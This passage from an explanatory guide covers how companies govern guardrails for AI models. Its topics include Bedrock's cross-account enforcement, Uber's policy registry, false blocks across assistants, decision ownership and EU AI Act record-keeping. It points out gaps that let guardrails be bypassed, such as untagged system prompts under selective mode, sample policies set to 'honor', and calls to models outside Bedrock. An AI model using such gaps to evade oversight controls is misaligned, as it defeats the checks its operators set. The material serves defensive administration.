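A product team can still add its own guardrails. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a guide from the preview stage, explains that guardrails set for the organisation, the account and the individual request all run, and that the strictest setting applies where they cover the same risk. For example, if the central team blocks only high-confidence findings of violence, the savings team can block medium-confidence ones too. But if the central team already blocks medium-confidence findings, the fraud team can't undo that.

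In Microsoft's Foundry, by contrast, an agent's guardrail replaces the model's. A company that set its minimum controls on the model would therefore have to check that each agent's own guardrail still included them.

Bedrock's enforcement leaves several things uncovered:

- Automated Reasoning checks. AWS warns that a guardrail containing them causes failures at run time when an organisation enforces it. If the bank wanted such a check on fee waivers, each team would have to call it from its own application.
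- Models outside Bedrock. A team that calls another vendor's model directly bypasses the minimum.
- Other regions. The administrator needs a separate guardrail for every AWS region where the minimum should apply.
- Exempted models. The administrator can exclude particular models, and if a model is on both the included and the excluded list, the exclusion wins.
- Most decisions about actions. The available safeguards check content, so the rule on sending bank cards to new addresses stays in the application's code.

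Developers can also tag parts of a prompt for a guardrail to check. The administrator chooses whether to respect those tags ("selective") or check everything ("comprehensive", the default). Under the selective setting, an untagged user message still gets a full check, but an untagged system prompt gets none. AWS recommends the comprehensive setting for companies that don't want to rely on developers to tag correctly. This control is easy to misconfigure. The preview guide told administrators to set an earlier version to "ignore" so that teams couldn't use tags to avoid the guardrail. But its sample policy used "honor", so administrators who copied it still let teams avoid the guardrail that way.

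### Uber's policy registry

At Uber, the team behind each agent maintains that agent's allowlist and its definitions of out-of-scope requests, because the team knows what its users legitimately ask for. Uber keeps the blocklist of attack patterns centrally, because knowledge of attacks is useful to every agent.

Pal and colleagues describe a registry that stores each agent's lists as versioned records in a database. Teams create and update their lists through it without waiting for the central team. The guardrail and the software that proposes revisions both read from the registry, so each agent's policy is defined in one place.

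Every agent refers to the central blocklist, which closes the gap that separate policies leave. But Uber also tests and releases each agent's policy as a frozen snapshot. If a new blocklist entry reaches all agents immediately, each one runs a policy that nobody has tested in that exact form. The paper does not explain how Uber reconciles the shared blocklist with the frozen snapshots.

### How one central change can cause false blocks everywhere

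Suppose someone tricks the invented bank's card assistant into listing another customer's payments in bulk, and the central team responds by adding "requests for long lists of transactions" to the shared blocklist. Few card customers ask for such lists, but small firms need them for bookkeeping and fraud investigators need them all day.

| Assistant | Legitimate messages a day | Share the new entry blocks | Extra false blocks a day |
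|---|---|---|---|
| Cards and accounts | 99,500 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Bookkeeping | 30,000 | 6% | 1,800 |
| Fraud investigation | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| The other nine | 265,000 | 0.02% | 53 |
| All 12 | 399,500 | 0.7% | 2,953 |

The overall false-block rate of 0.7% would be within a company-wide limit of 1%, even though the entry has made one assistant nearly unusable for investigators. About 95% of the false blocks occur in two assistants that handle less than a tenth of the traffic. The central team, which tested the entry on the card assistant, would notice almost no problems.

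Pal and colleagues report no such incident at Uber. Their benchmark shows that the mechanism is plausible, since adding a blocklist to an allowlist more than doubled false blocks. However, it tested one combined policy at a time, not a change across many live agents.

Configuration mistakes can do more damage than a badly chosen rule. AWS warns that one malformed guardrail identifier in a Bedrock policy makes every Bedrock call fail in all the accounts the policy covers. According to the preview guide, models that don't support guardrails, including embedding models, return an error when an organisation enforces one. If the bank's administrator forgot to exclude embedding models, assistants that use them to search documents could lose that function. Capacity is another risk, because the central guardrail's work counts towards each account's usage limits, and a busy assistant might exceed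 them on the day the minimum takes effect.

AWS advises administrators to attach a new policy to a few accounts first and check the combined policy those accounts receive. The bank goes further with a new rule, running it in shadow mode on all 12 assistants and applying the limit on false blocks to each one separately. In an emergency, the bank uses the rule to block immediately in the assistant under attack and runs it in shadow mode for a day in the others, unless the harm would be irreversible there too.

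The bank's logs also record whether a central or a local guardrail stopped a message. Without this record, the bookkeeping team could spend days adjusting its own rules to fix refusals caused by the shared blocklist.

### Where oversight should sit

Two studies from the Center for Information Systems Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) address the wider question of how much a company should control centrally. Both use "guardrails" or "governance" to cover committees and procedures as well as software.

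Alan Thorogood, Peter Reynolds and Asif Gill interviewed 48 leaders at 28 organisations. MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails* reports their conclusion that a company can't sustain a unique set of controls for every AI application and should place its controls where oversight has the most effect. They name four such areas: architecture compliance, innovation management, workforce enablement and supplier governance.

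Architecture matters most for a guardrails toolkit. One approach in the study separates data, models and agents into three connected platforms, each with its own controls. The agent platform logs what agents do, limits what they can access and passes some decisions to people. If the bank's 12 assistants all ran on such a platform, the central team could enforce its minimum guardrails there instead of asking 12 teams to install them. It also makes sense for the central team to oversee suppliers, because a vendor's change to a detector can affect every assistant that uses it.

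The second study, *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* by Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, describes a global financial firm, called FinCo, where a central team controlled too much. After employees began using unapproved AI tools, FinCo spent close to a year on a company-wide policy that was out of date when it was finished. Regional committees reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals once a month, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones once a quarter. One low-risk prototype with no sensitive data waited six months for approval. Employees needed two sign-offs to use an internal chat tool that already masked personal data and logged conversations. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, which spread more widely than before.

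A highly regulated organisation in the same study avoided the queue by sending only high-risk projects to a full committee. Medium-risk projects could go ahead on platforms with built-in controls, and low-risk ones could use approved tools without review. The organisation later checked whether the projects' risk had changed.

Interviews are a good way to find out how leaders divide control and where they think it went wrong. FinCo's six-month wait, for example, explains why people there looked for ways around the process. But leaders may not know what employees do with unapproved tools, and the study doesn't count such use before or after. Neither study measures false blocks or false allows, so neither can show that any division of control makes an assistant safer. Van der Meulen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which organisations with well-developed minimal policies halved the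 time they took to make complex decisions, but those organisations may already have been better run. Member companies, including banks and consultancies, fund the centre and are likely to welcome its advice to keep governance light.

Even so, the invented bank should take FinCo's queue seriously. If each of its 12 teams revised one rule a week, a monthly committee would face 52 changes per meeting. It couldn't examine them properly, and a team with a faulty rule would keep refusing customers until the next meeting.

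### Who decides and who answers

The bank therefore assigns four decisions to named people. The arrangement in the table is invented.

| Decision | For the minimum | For a local rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a rule or a change | Head of the central team and two product heads | A trained reviewer from outside the product team |
| Accept the remaining risk | Chief risk officer | The executive in charge of the product, within limits set by the chief risk officer |
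| Grant an exception | The rule's owner in the central team | The rule's owner |
| Answer for an incident | The executive in charge of the product | The executive in charge of the product |

Product heads help approve the minimum guardrails because they will receive the complaints if these are too strict. Local rules are reviewed by someone outside the team because the people who wrote a rule tend to read it as they meant it. The reviewer can approve a local change the same day, while changes to the minimum need approval from three people.

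Accepting the remaining risk is a separate decision from approving the rule. The card assistant's guardrail misses about 100 violations a day at the threshold the bank chose, and someone has to accept responsibility for them. That person shouldn't be an engineer, because engineers can't compensate customers or shut the assistant down. The product's executive can do both, but may have a bonus that depends on how many people use the assistant, so the chief risk officer limits how much risk the executive can accept.

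An exception should be narrow and temporary. When the new blocklist entry stops small firms from getting their transaction lists, the rule's owner exempts the bookkeeping assistant for 30 days. During those 30 days, the assistant may send lists only to the email address the bank already has on file. The record includes the assistant, the rule, the reason, the extra safeguard and the end date.

The technology may make such an exception awkward. In Bedrock, the bookkeeping team can't loosen the central guardrail, so the central team has to assign a different guardrail to the bookkeeping team's account. An administrator can't attach a policy to anything smaller than an account, so if two assistants share an account, both get the exception. The bank therefore gives each assistant its own account.

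After an incident, the central team and the product team could each blame the other's guardrail. The bank makes the product's executive answerable to customers and regulators in every case. It then uses the logs to identify whose guardrail failed, and that team has to repair it. If the failure happened under an exception, the person who granted it has to explain why the extra safeguard wasn't enough.

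### Records and the EU's AI Act

Regulators may ask to see how a company made these decisions. The European Union's AI Act sets obligations according to the risk a system poses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Older compliance guides may therefore give the wrong dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current ones.

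| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use. The bank's card assistant answers questions and replaces cards, so it probably isn't high-risk. It could become high-risk if a developer connected a tool that decides who gets a loan, and the bank would have about a year to prepare for the stricter rules.

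A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though the Act lists its use as high-risk. According to the amendment's preamble, the provider must still document that assessment before putting the system into service, and national authorities should be able to request it. The bank writes such an assessment for all 12 assistants because the reasoning is much easier to record at the time than to reconstruct later.

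The new bans cover systems intended to produce the forbidden images, and also systems that foreseeably can produce them and lack adequate safeguards. In a rare explicit mention of guardrails in EU legislation, the preamble lists "runtime prompt guardrails" as a possible safeguard, along with filters and training the model to refuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company that offers an image generator therefore needs a guardrail, test results, and records of how it corrected reported misuse. A guardrail against these images is a good candidate for the mandatory minimum, since no product team has a legitimate reason to opt out.

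The amendment may also help with fairness checks. To find out whether a guardrail wrongly refuses one ethnic group more often than others, a bank needs sensitive data that privacy law normally restricts. An existing permission to process such data for detecting and correcting bias covered only providers of high-risk systems. The preamble extends it to other providers and to companies that use AI. The permission is exceptional and applies only where the processing is strictly necessary, so the bank has to record why less sensitive data, such as the language of the chat, would not be enough.

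Technical standards offer little detail so far. A high-risk system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management for providers of AI systems.

The bank therefore decides most of its record-keeping itself. For every version of a rule, central or local, it keeps the text, the test results, the approver's name and the dates when the version was in force in each assistant. It stores exceptions and signed acceptances of risk with these records. It has to keep them all at least as long as the two-year log of verdicts, because a log entry such as "blocked under version 14" can't be understood without the text of version 14. Twice a year, an internal auditor picks 20 old refusals and asks the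 responsible team for the rule, the reason for it and the name of the person who approved it.
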